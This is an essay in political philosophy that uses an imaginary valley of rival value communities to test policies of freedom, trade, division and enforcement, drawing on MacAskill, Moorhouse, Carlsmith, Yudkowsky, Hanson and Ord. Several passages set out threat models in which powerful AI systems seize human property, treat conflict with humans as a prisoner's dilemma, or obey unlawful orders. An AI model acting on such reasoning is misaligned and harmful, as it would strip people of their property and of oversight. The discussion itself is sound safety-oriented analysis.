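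The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use gambles to measure value in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). On their measure, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the second for certain. A similar test in the valley would offer each community a coin toss between all the land and none of it, in place of its 30 units. The toss is worth 45 units by a proportional standard, so it is better than the sure 30. By the levelling standard, it is worth 50% of the maximum, far less than the 95% the community already has.

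The shape also matters to a council that doesn't know which standard is true. Suppose the council thinks the pleasure standard has probability *p*, what each of the three communities does has value only by its own standard, and the best outcome by each standard would be equally good if that standard were true. If the standards are proportional, an equal split achieves 33% of the best possible value whichever is true, so giving everything to the pleasure group has a higher expected value once *p* exceeds one third. If they level off, the split achieves 95%, so *p* has to exceed 0.95. A council can therefore think the pleasure standard is probably false and still have a reason to impose it if value is proportional, unless leaving people free would help it find the truth.

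The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that the best outcomes are equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare several ways of putting different standards on one scale. They think the more plausible ways make the gap between extinction and the best future larger under a proportional standard than under a levelling one. A council that agreed with them would give the waste objection more weight.

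### How narrow is the target?

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how many possible futures would come close to the best that humanity could achieve. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, defining "best feasible" as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great". They consider only futures in which humanity survives and people try no harder than today to bring about the very best outcome.

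Their test case, "common-sense utopia", is close to what a defender of maximal freedom might hope for. A hundred billion happy people live as they like without harming others, nature recovers, and animals suffer very little. Yet this future could miss most of the possible value without anyone living there feeling that anything is wrong. Its people might settle one solar system when they could have filled galaxies with flourishing lives. They might own digital beings who deserve better. They might also pursue knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters, or the reverse.

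One reason for this pessimism is that a future's value may be the product of several factors. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, which is only 7% of the score of the best feasible future in this model, about 0.48.

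Multiplying a future's scores on separate factors is plausible for some flaws, because a future without any consciousness might be worthless however much knowledge it contained. It is less plausible for others, since a valley without music could still be a good place to live. If a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth, the product is about 0.07 but the average is 0.74. Anyone who thinks that goods mostly add up will therefore count many more futures as good.

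Another reason is the number of galaxies people could reach. There are about 20 billion, so by a proportional standard a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. People would also have to use the galaxies' resources well, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses to be far better than almost all others.

This conclusion sometimes applies to levelling standards too. If value levels off only for the universe as a whole, which is probably enormous, humanity can change the total so little that the standard is nearly proportional over that range. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that only a few, rather implausible standards make a mostly great future easy to reach.

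The method requires a standard that ranks every pair of uncertain prospects. Value pluralists deny that such a ranking is possible. If a world of contemplation and a world of discovery are incommensurable, there may be no single best future against which to measure the loss. So the result is mainly a problem for monists, and for pluralists who think rankings are usually available.

A future worth a tiny fraction of the best also need not be barren, as Fin Moorhouse cautions in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. It might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed. Most of the value it lacks would have belonged to people who never come to exist. A utilitarian regrets their absence, but those people have no claim against the council.

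### Can someone who welcomes other minds be indifferent to their values?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argues that some agents would create nothing of worth at all. In *Value is Fragile*, on the Read the Sequences site, he imagines a tolerant critic who would let the future go its own way, even if agents quite unlike us ran it. He replies in roughly these steps:

1. Good things come about because some agent values them and acts to create them.
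2. Human values have many parts, and the loss of a single part can ruin everything else.
3. Most possible goals leave out several of these parts.
4. Agents with such goals would therefore fill the future with things that nobody has reason to want.

A mind that never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever. Another might enjoy the feeling of having helped a friend without helping anyone. An agent with no interest in consciousness might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky's usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

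In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky adds that he would welcome a galaxy of non-organic beings whose daily lives we could not understand. He thinks his disagreement with more trusting people is about what would happen, and that they would be as horrified as he is if they saw what a paperclip maximiser did with the galaxies. Welcoming many kinds of mind is itself a standard of value, and a world of paperclips is a disaster by that standard.

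The argument refutes the view that every standard is worth realising. It is weaker when applied to the valley, where the monks, bathers and scholars all dislike monotony and care about what is real. A claim about most *possible* goals need not hold for agents whose goals come from a common human history.

The argument is also mainly about which agents to create. The council could forbid anyone to build a paperclip maximiser. This would limit the builder's freedom but not the maximiser's, since it would never exist. If one already lived in the valley and kept to 30 units of land, the others would lose only those units, and the loss would be catastrophic only if the maximiser took the rest.

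### Small differences between humans

Joe Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* that the same reasoning may count against other people as well as machines. Agents with different standards can agree about ordinary cases, such as giving to charity, and still create very different worlds if given unlimited power. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who jokes that utilitarianism taken far enough would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

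Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life inside a machine that simulates one. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost everything of value, so by his standard these friends are like paperclip maximisers. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, considers galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much as it can. It calls this future "an incomprehensible tragedy", though a classical utilitarian might call it the best future possible.

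Carlsmith also imagines utilitarians splitting into factions with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, each of which thinks the others' hedonium is worthless. If such small differences are enough to make a future worthless, nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even trust their own later self with it, since a book or a love affair might change what they value.

Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He questions the argument's assumptions and thinks plenty of humans would create something much better than paperclips. He says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people would converge if they reflected for long enough. He suggests looking at the balance of power instead. People have never shared one standard, and they live together partly because none of them can remake the whole world. A reader of the essay adds that if every new agent with different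 values were a loss to the rest of us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, and he doubts that it is.

This is a good reason to prevent any one agent, even a council of utilitarians, from controlling everything. But Carlsmith warns that dividing power is not enough. A world shared by makers of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks has no dictator but may still contain nothing good. Agents who care about good things also need enough power to protect them.

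### Freedom to create victims

Someone who fills his land with paperclips wastes it, but some other uses are worse than leaving the land bare. A villager might build conscious artificial minds on his own land and torment them for fun. He takes nothing from his neighbours, so a council that considered only the three communities would have no complaint against him.

The defender of maximal freedom can answer that the victims are agents too, with standards of their own that they cannot live by while he torments them. They have a claim to live by those standards, however recently he created them. The council can therefore stop him to protect their freedom, without ranking his standard below anyone else's.

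This answer fails if the victims accept their condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will be able to design digital beings that never complain about servitude and may even enjoy it. If such a being is in pain but wants to stay, releasing it would go against its wishes, and discounting those wishes because its maker engineered them would again mean relying on autonomy. If the being is happy, a hedonist may see nothing wrong, while others think it wrong to own anyone who has moral status. The council has to take a side, and it cannot decide which by counting freedoms.

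The answer also fails if people dispute whether the victims count. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens cannot do. Like dogs, chickens fall outside the maximal freedom policy, so if the council bans cruelty to them, it must do so because suffering is bad.

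How much a little cruelty matters depends on how a standard combines good and bad. Suppose people use 80 units of the valley well and the tormentor uses 10. By the proportional standard, the valley achieves (80 − 10)/90, or 78% of the maximum. If the levelling formula applies separately to the good and the bad, the 80 good units contribute nearly 100% and the 10 bad units subtract 63%, leaving 37%. One cruel landholder can therefore remove most of the value by the levelling standard, even though sharing the land equally among the communities loses only 5%.

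MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a much larger case, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars, and a standard by which one solar system of happy people is a mostly great future. If that standard counts good and bad separately and weights them equally, the future falls below half its possible value when only one part in 10²² of its resources goes to something bad. They also consider subtracting the bad from the good before applying the formula, so that 80 good units and 10 bad ones count as 70 good ones. The valley then loses almost no value, but enough happiness elsewhere can make up for any amount of torment.

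Some philosophers deny that happiness can make up for torment. Ajantaival (2024) describes a family of "minimalist" views on which no added good can by itself counterbalance suffering elsewhere. He objects that the usual approach, which subtracts bad from good, can rate a life with long periods of unbearable agony above a completely untroubled one if the agony comes with enough joy. On a minimalist view, the bathers' pleasure does not offset the suffering of the tormentor's victims. Ajantaival also argues against trying to end suffering by emptying the world of life, and recommends nonviolence as a practically absolute rule.

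### Impose, persuade or exclude?

The waste objection gives someone a reason to impose a standard only if they know fairly precisely what to maximise. If the target is as narrow as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, the council needs to know more than that pleasure is the only good. Two classical utilitarians still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

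Suppose there are 100 equally likely versions of the pleasure standard, all proportional, and what each one favors is worthless by the others. Imposing one version achieves an expected 1% of the possible value, and so does dividing the land equally among all 100. If a free valley had a 10% chance of discovering the right version and then adopting it, leaving people free would achieve about ten times as much expected value as either. A council that imposed a standard might also make several of the errors on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, such as banning the most valuable goods or locking in values that nobody has thought through.

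They conclude that a narrow target mostly does not give each person a reason to seek power. In their example, someone has a billionth of all power and spends a lifetime increasing it a hundredfold. If nobody else ever came to share that person's values, this would add about one millionth of the value that complete control would bring. If people and other agents tend to converge under good conditions, the same person could probably do more by making humanity likelier to survive or to flourish. The forum post *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that MacAskill recommends working towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than towards one narrow ideal.

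But persuasion may recover only part of the loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on the right standard and act on it, even with superintelligent advisers. An objective truth about value, if there is one, may seem so alien to people that it doesn't motivate them. If there is none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to end up in the same place. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. MacAskill now expects the future to achieve 5–10% of its potential value if humanity survives. He and Moorhouse place more hope in a minority who aim at the good and bargain with everyone else.

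A utilitarian who is sure of a precise, proportional standard will not find this reason enough to leave the monks alone. The defender of maximal freedom has to reply that institutions owe the monks something that more well-being elsewhere cannot make up for. The utilitarian will reject that premise, but the council has no more reason to accept the utilitarian's premise than the defender's.

The objection from suffering is harder to resist, but meeting it requires much less than imposing a single standard. People can still pursue pleasure, contemplation and knowledge under a ban on tormenting conscious beings, and only those whose standards favour torment lose much by it. The council should enforce such a ban even where the victims have no value standard or have learned not to complain. It must then admit that it is restricting freedom because suffering is bad. The valley's butcher is a harder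 case, because his neighbours disagree about whether his animals' suffering matters and many of them value what he sells. The council could ban the cruellest methods with little loss to anyone and leave the scholar who opposes him free to persuade the rest.

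## Can law, trade or division keep the peace between rival standards?

Even a council that wants to leave the communities free has to stop them from fighting over the valley. They could live under a common law, divide the land and keep apart, or bargain for what each wants from the others. The monks, bathers and scholars don't have to agree about what is valuable for any of these to work, but someone must be willing and able to enforce the terms.

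### Law without shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people who want to live in peace should care more about sharing laws than sharing values. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would look for a place with a use for their skills, cheap goods and little crime, rather than compare how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. Hanson was writing about future robots, and he argued that if they get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, people need not care much what it is. Even if robots became far more capable than humans, he thought, humans could live like pensioners in a foreign country, on income from property that the robots respected.

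Similar values can even make neighbours less welcome. Hanson pointed out that people who love the same hiking trails crowd one another. The contemplative order might rather live beside the baths than beside a second order that wanted the same woods.

Katja Grace, who writes about the risks of AI, replied that shared values would in principle be better than trade, if sharing values means that other agents want *you* to get what you want. A bather who cared about the monks' prayers as much as the monks do would keep quiet without any law. But Grace agreed that law deserves more attention in practice, because outsiders can check conduct more easily than motives. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers toilet breaks, but it is almost impossible to tell whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values. The more capable an agent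 is, the harder its plans are to predict, and the more its neighbours need it to follow simple rules. Grace made an exception for an AI system that gained control so quickly that only its programmer had any say, because in that case the system's values would matter most.

A practical argument for the maximal freedom policy is that the council can see whether a bather has crossed into the order's woods, but not what he values.

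### Why would the strong obey?

Law gives little protection from a party strong enough to ignore it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice decide by running over a board marked with options. The humans would soon hold nearly all the real power. In the same way, powerful AI systems could respect one another's property and still take what humans own. They would not see one another as thieves for doing so, just as people don't call a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

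In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that legal incentives will protect humans once AI systems hold most of the hard power. A reader of that essay replies that the strong need not act as one group. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they do not see themselves as a group, and anyone who tried to organise them would risk exposure with each new recruit.

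In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive defends Hanson's view more fully. Alaska has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property, and the other 49 states could take it by amending the Constitution or by force. Guive thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property. People would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

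Suppose each community in the valley has 30 units of land and any two can overpower the third. The bathers and scholars could seize the monks' woods and hold 45 units each. But the monks could then offer the scholars 50 units to change sides, keep 40, and leave the bathers with nothing. Some pair can always gain by overturning a division, so every community has a reason to treat the present boundaries as fixed. Guive calls secure property a focal point, something people keep to because they expect others to. The communities would have just as much reason to keep unfair boundaries.

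Guive accepts that the argument fails if one agent can defeat all the others alone, if the strong can coordinate perfectly, or if an obvious line separates those who keep their rights from those who lose them. Europeans who colonised Tasmania in the nineteenth century killed many of its inhabitants and removed the survivors to a penal colony. The two societies had met suddenly and shared no legal system. An ice cream seller on a beach is also far weaker than Amazon, but the same law covers both, and Amazon leaves the seller alone. Guive concludes that humans would be safer if AI systems joined the human property system gradually and had rights within it, since denying them rights would give them a common grievance.

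Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law could trap humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to disable or destroy the other, whatever the other did, even though the conflict would harm both. Giving AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage would let the two sides make many small exchanges, so each would lose something by attacking.

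How much each group would lose by ending trade depends on how long the trade is otherwise likely to last. Suppose the pleasure group would gain 30 once by seizing the woods, but gains 5 a year from peaceful trade with the monks. If trade has a 90% chance of continuing after each year, its expected total is 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50, so peace is worth more than seizure. At 80%, the total is 25, so seizure is worth more. If the monks have nothing to sell, they are protected only by other groups' conscience or fear of being attacked next.

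### Respecting boundaries

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith considers what conscience might add to law, trade and division. Carlsmith thinks many humans differ from Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, in more than their goals, because they give some weight to what other agents want. If aliens do not want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them, even if their way of life seems pointless.

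Carlsmith imagines a group of people who are unusual only in spending their money on making paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, so a liberal has no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors. He then supposes that they work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, and come to own most of the world's resources through honest exchange. Other people keep secure and ample property, but most of the future consists of paperclips.

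Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, but very different from a future in which the paperclip makers kill everyone and take their property. People may use force to defend their boundaries, and they may compete for unclaimed resources while everyone's boundaries are secure. If they attack the paperclip makers to put the land to better use, they are the aggressors.

He admits that an ethics of boundaries leaves hard questions to settle, including when something comes to belong to someone, whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor agents who want staples. He does not claim that liberalism is a neutral arbiter, and he accepts that a world could respect property and democratic procedure and still lose love, beauty and even consciousness.

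The three communities would answer Carlsmith's questions differently. The scholars, for example, may believe the meadow belongs partly to the plants. Respect for boundaries can keep the peace only after someone has drawn them, and liberals will still need hard power against agents who do not respect them.

### Splitting the valley or fighting for it

Suppose three equally strong communities have to decide whether to take a third of the valley each or enter a contest in which the winner takes all of it. The table gives the expected value to one community, where 1 is the value of the whole valley by its own standard. The last two columns assume that fighting ruins a fifth of the land.

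| How value depends on land | Equal split | Contest without costs | Contest with costs | Chance of winning needed to prefer the costly contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 42% |
| Rises with the square root | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rises with the square | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 17% |

A community with a levelling standard, such as the square root one, has a strong reason to accept the split. With a proportional standard, the two options would be equal if fighting caused no losses, so the split is better. Only a standard by which land becomes more valuable as holdings grow favours the fight. For example, the scholars might need most of the valley to build a single instrument, and a third of the instrument would be of little use to them.

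Equal shares are also less secure when the communities differ in strength. Suppose everyone's standard is proportional, and the pleasure group has a 60% chance of winning while the others have 20% each. Fighting would leave 72 usable units, so the pleasure group expects 43.2 and the others expect 14.4 each. The pleasure group would therefore rather fight than accept an equal share of 30. A split of 50, 20 and 20 would give every community more than it expects from fighting, but the pleasure group would get the extra land because it is dangerous, and the monks have little reason to respect that basis for the split.

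Even this bargain could fail for two reasons that Guive takes from bargaining theory. First, communities may hide or misjudge their strength. If each of the three believes it has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 36 units from a fight and refuses a share of 30, though their actual chances cannot total more than 100%. Second, a growing community cannot easily commit to accepting the same share later. If the monks expect the pleasure group to be twice as strong in ten years, they may prefer to fight now.

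### A universe for each person

The extreme form of division gives each agent a separate world. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes that superintelligent AI systems run a simulated universe for every person and continually adjust it to that person's values. Nobody would then have to combine everyone's values into a single goal for an AI system, which he considers probably impossible without sacrificing someone's interests. People could visit one another's universes, or share one if they accepted a common set of values and kept a right to "divorce".

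Yampolskiy claims this is better for all agents except those who value making things worse for others. The exception should also cover agents who care about what happens outside the simulation. A missionary wants to save real souls, and the scholars want to find out how the actual valley works. A perfect simulation of a grateful convert or a new orchid would not give them what they care about. Yampolskiy also suggests that users might need to forget they are living in a simulation, which a scholar who valued the truth would have good reason to refuse.

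Yampolskiy acknowledges further weaknesses. Some agents may want to stop others from living as they choose, and may sabotage the simulations or the physical world that supports them. A superintelligent system would also have to divide computing resources among the universes, so people with proportional standards would still compete for a larger share. A user could choose to be a tyrant, and unless the simulated subjects felt nothing, the council would again have to deal with the freedom to create victims. Everyone would also depend completely on whoever controlled the machines.

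### Moral trade

Agents who still share a world can sometimes turn a disagreement into a bargain. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out. Both also admire Oxfam, a charity that fights poverty, so they agree to give it the combined $2,000 instead.

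The deal can work even if each thinks their own side campaigns twice as effectively as the other. Rebecca would then count the two original gifts as a net $500 for her side. Giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better by her standard if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar spent on her campaign. Christopher can reason the same way.

In the valley, suppose the monks would gain 8 by their standard if the baths were silent at dawn, and the bathers would lose 2 by theirs. The bathers would gain 6 from using a spring in the order's woods, and the monks would lose 1. If they exchange silence for access, the monks are better off by 7 and the bathers by 4. Moral trade doesn't require the council to compare the 7 and the 4 on a common scale, because each community weighs only its own gains against its own losses. But a monk who thinks the spring is sacred may refuse to let anyone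 bathe in it, whatever the bathers offer.

Groups that can't agree on a joint project may still accept a lottery. Suppose the order and the scholars could together restore either the chapel or the library. Each rates its own building at 10, the other's at 2, and working alone on something smaller at 4. Each would therefore rather work alone than help with the other's building. But a coin toss to choose the building is worth (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 to each, so both should accept it. Ord also suggests alternating between projects or compensating whoever gives way.

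Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is that the parties must be able to trust each other. In another of his examples, Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as her friend Paul eats no meat. Paul can ask to see her receipts, and both could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated. Victoria will find it harder to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, in which case she is paying for nothing. Paul may not know either, and no contract can settle the question.

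Existing markets for moral trade are small. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes, and a federal appeals court later held that such swaps were lawful if people made them honestly and without payment. In 2012 the founder of Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. The site closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved questions about election law. Ord expects moral trade to achieve less than ordinary trade has, though he thinks the gains could be large.

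### How much can trade recover?

Trade could greatly reduce the loss from letting people pursue mistaken standards. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two groups agreeing on a division like Bostrom's: people who want a comfortable human civilisation take the Milky Way, and a smaller group of utilitarians takes the other galaxies. Both groups get nearly everything they want, because more galaxies would add little value by the first group's standard. Groups can also gain from trade if they want different places or differ in how patient they are or how much risk they will accept.

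Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two standards at once. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group has half the resources, and each standard counts value as proportional to the resources used. Working separately, each group achieves 50% of what it could with all the resources. If a joint project using all the resources is 90% as good by each group's standard as that group's ideal, both achieve 90%. If it is only 40% as good, they should work separately.

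Moorhouse and MacAskill think the second result is more likely for proportional standards, because the best use of resources by one standard will probably be nearly worthless by another. Similar standards can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two people who value the worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. A classical utilitarian among other agents with proportional standards would therefore recover little of the loss through trade.

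Several other things can prevent good trades. If a few people hold all the power, the correct standard may have no one to represent it in the bargaining. A majority can also ban what a minority values most. The pleasure group has 120 of the valley's 180 inhabitants, so under simple majority rule it could outlaw vows of silence just because it found them gloomy. Since the group would gain little from the ban, the monks could perhaps offer it something in return for dropping the ban, but they would then be giving something up for a freedom they should already have had.

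Threats are worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. If he pays, she can spend the money on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value by some standards, as the tormentor's small holding did in the valley. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct standard may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose resources to those who do. They think that if threats could be prevented, only proportional standards would stop trade from leading to a mostly great future. But they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

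Threats can be hard to tell from offers. A bather who enjoys drumming at midnight and agrees to stop for a fee from the monks is making a moral trade, but if he bought the drum only to get the fee, he is extorting them. He behaves the same way in both cases, which differ in what he would have done if the monks could not pay. Ord's problem of trust therefore becomes a problem for the law. The council could avoid judging motives by giving the monks a right to quiet at night, but that would limit the freedom of bathers who sincerely love drumming.

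### Who wins under free competition?

Even if the communities never fight or threaten one another, small differences in growth can put one of them in control. Suppose a group with 1% of all wealth reinvests nearly everything, so its wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. Without anyone breaking a law or losing property, the group would own half of all wealth after about 240 years and 90% after about 350.

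In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether agents with good values would lose such a competition. He is more worried about agents whose values give them an advantage than about losses that everyone would like to avoid, as in an arms race where both countries would prefer smaller arsenals and can gain from an agreement. One reassuring view, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, is that good agents can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power and then use that power for better things. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could therefore behave alike until they start using the power they have gained.

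The assumption fails for what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A utilitarian who copied it would have no resources left for its own goals. The locust would also gain nothing from an agreement to slow down, because it wants to burn resources. Less extreme agents can have similar advantages. Someone who refuses to lie, stops to reflect or protects frail people may fall behind someone who does none of these.

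How much this matters depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. One commenter on the talk thinks defence is about 80% likely to prevail in space, and concludes that leaving locusts free would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is less confident about the physics. He also allows that a world of locusts might keep some good things, since agents who build spaceships need intelligence and may be conscious.

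Competition could also favour generous people. Forethought's essay points out that people who want to help future generations have a reason to save more, so their share of wealth may grow. But a patient agent may save for any purpose, including making as many paperclips as possible.

Carlsmith believes that the best futures would need much control over competition, at least where locusts are involved. The council might ban the creation of locusts or limit how fast anyone may grow. He finds such powers frightening because they could lead to tyranny or stop people from learning and exploring.

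The valley's council could use a milder rule, such as limiting each community to 45 units. This would keep the pleasure group from buying the whole valley, but once the group reached the limit, the monks could no longer sell it land, so both would lose some freedom. As Nozick warned about patterned principles, the council would have to keep interfering with voluntary exchanges. A defender of maximal freedom can justify the rule if it prevents a larger loss of freedom later, but the council would have to predict how a dominant community would use its power, and one like Carlsmith's peaceful paperclip makers would do nothing wrong with it.

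### Tolerating the intolerant

Some groups announce that they would end everyone else's freedom if they could. Suppose a fourth community preaches conquest and has begun to win elections in the valley. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper described the paradox of tolerance: a society that tolerates even people who want to destroy tolerance may lose it. In his related paradox of freedom, unlimited freedom lets bullies enslave the meek.

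Popper thought it would be most unwise to suppress intolerant groups as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he wanted societies to claim a right to use force if a group rejected argument and taught its followers to answer it with fists or pistols. Rawls similarly held in *A Theory of Justice* that a just society should restrict an intolerant sect only when the tolerant sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

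The maximal freedom policy can adopt this limit without contradiction, because it already lets the council restrict freedom to protect freedom. But identifying the danger is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on toleration warns that people who call a group intolerant are often one-sided and intolerant themselves. For example, the bathers might call the monks intolerant because the monks disapprove of nearly everything the bathers do.

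Honest officials would make mistakes too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 strict groups would attack their neighbours if they became strong enough, and the council classifies each group correctly 90% of the time. It bans 45 dangerous groups and 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the banned groups are harmless. It also misses five dangerous groups, which may be the ones that have learned to sound moderate.

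The council does better to judge groups by their actions. It can let the fourth community preach conquest, and act when its members store weapons, threaten voters or refuse to obey the courts. But a group may be too strong to stop by the time it acts. Germany's constitution therefore lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to abolish the free democratic order. A council could reasonably copy this rule if its courts were independent, but the bathers' majority could misuse the power.

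### Who restrains the enforcer?

Every arrangement in the valley needs an enforcer, even Nozick's framework, in which people can leave. An enforcer strong enough to stop the most powerful community is also strong enough to take that community's land. The pleasure group might bribe the guards, fill the council with its own members, or persuade officials that the monks would benefit from less silence.

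The council can make capture harder by dividing enforcement power. For example, each community could choose a third of the guards, an independent court could review every use of force, and voters could dismiss the council. But two communities could still conspire against the third, and voters cannot dismiss a council that controls the only weapons. Another safeguard is that a ruler needs the cooperation of many people, who might refuse. If AI systems carried out the orders instead, that safeguard would be lost unless their makers designed them to refuse unlawful orders.

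The founders of the valley could instead make some rights impossible to change. This would protect the monks from a hostile majority, but it would also preserve the founders' mistakes. The United States Constitution of 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. If the valley's founders decided that only humans could have rights, and someone later built an artificial person, that person's owner could delete it at will. If they made all land permanently private, and one field was later found to contain the only source of a medicine, the field's owner could withhold the medicine from the sick.

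The council could make some rights much harder to change than others. Requiring all three communities to agree to every change would let whoever profited from a mistake veto its correction, while letting a bare majority change anything would allow the pleasure group to take the woods next year. Protection from killing and the right to leave are good candidates for the strictest safeguards, since nearly every standard requires its followers to be alive and able to act on it. The founders are more likely to have made mistakes about the boundaries of property and about who counts as an agent. The council should review those rules at fixed intervals, requiring a large majority to take something away from a minority and a smaller one to extend protection to agents the founders left out.
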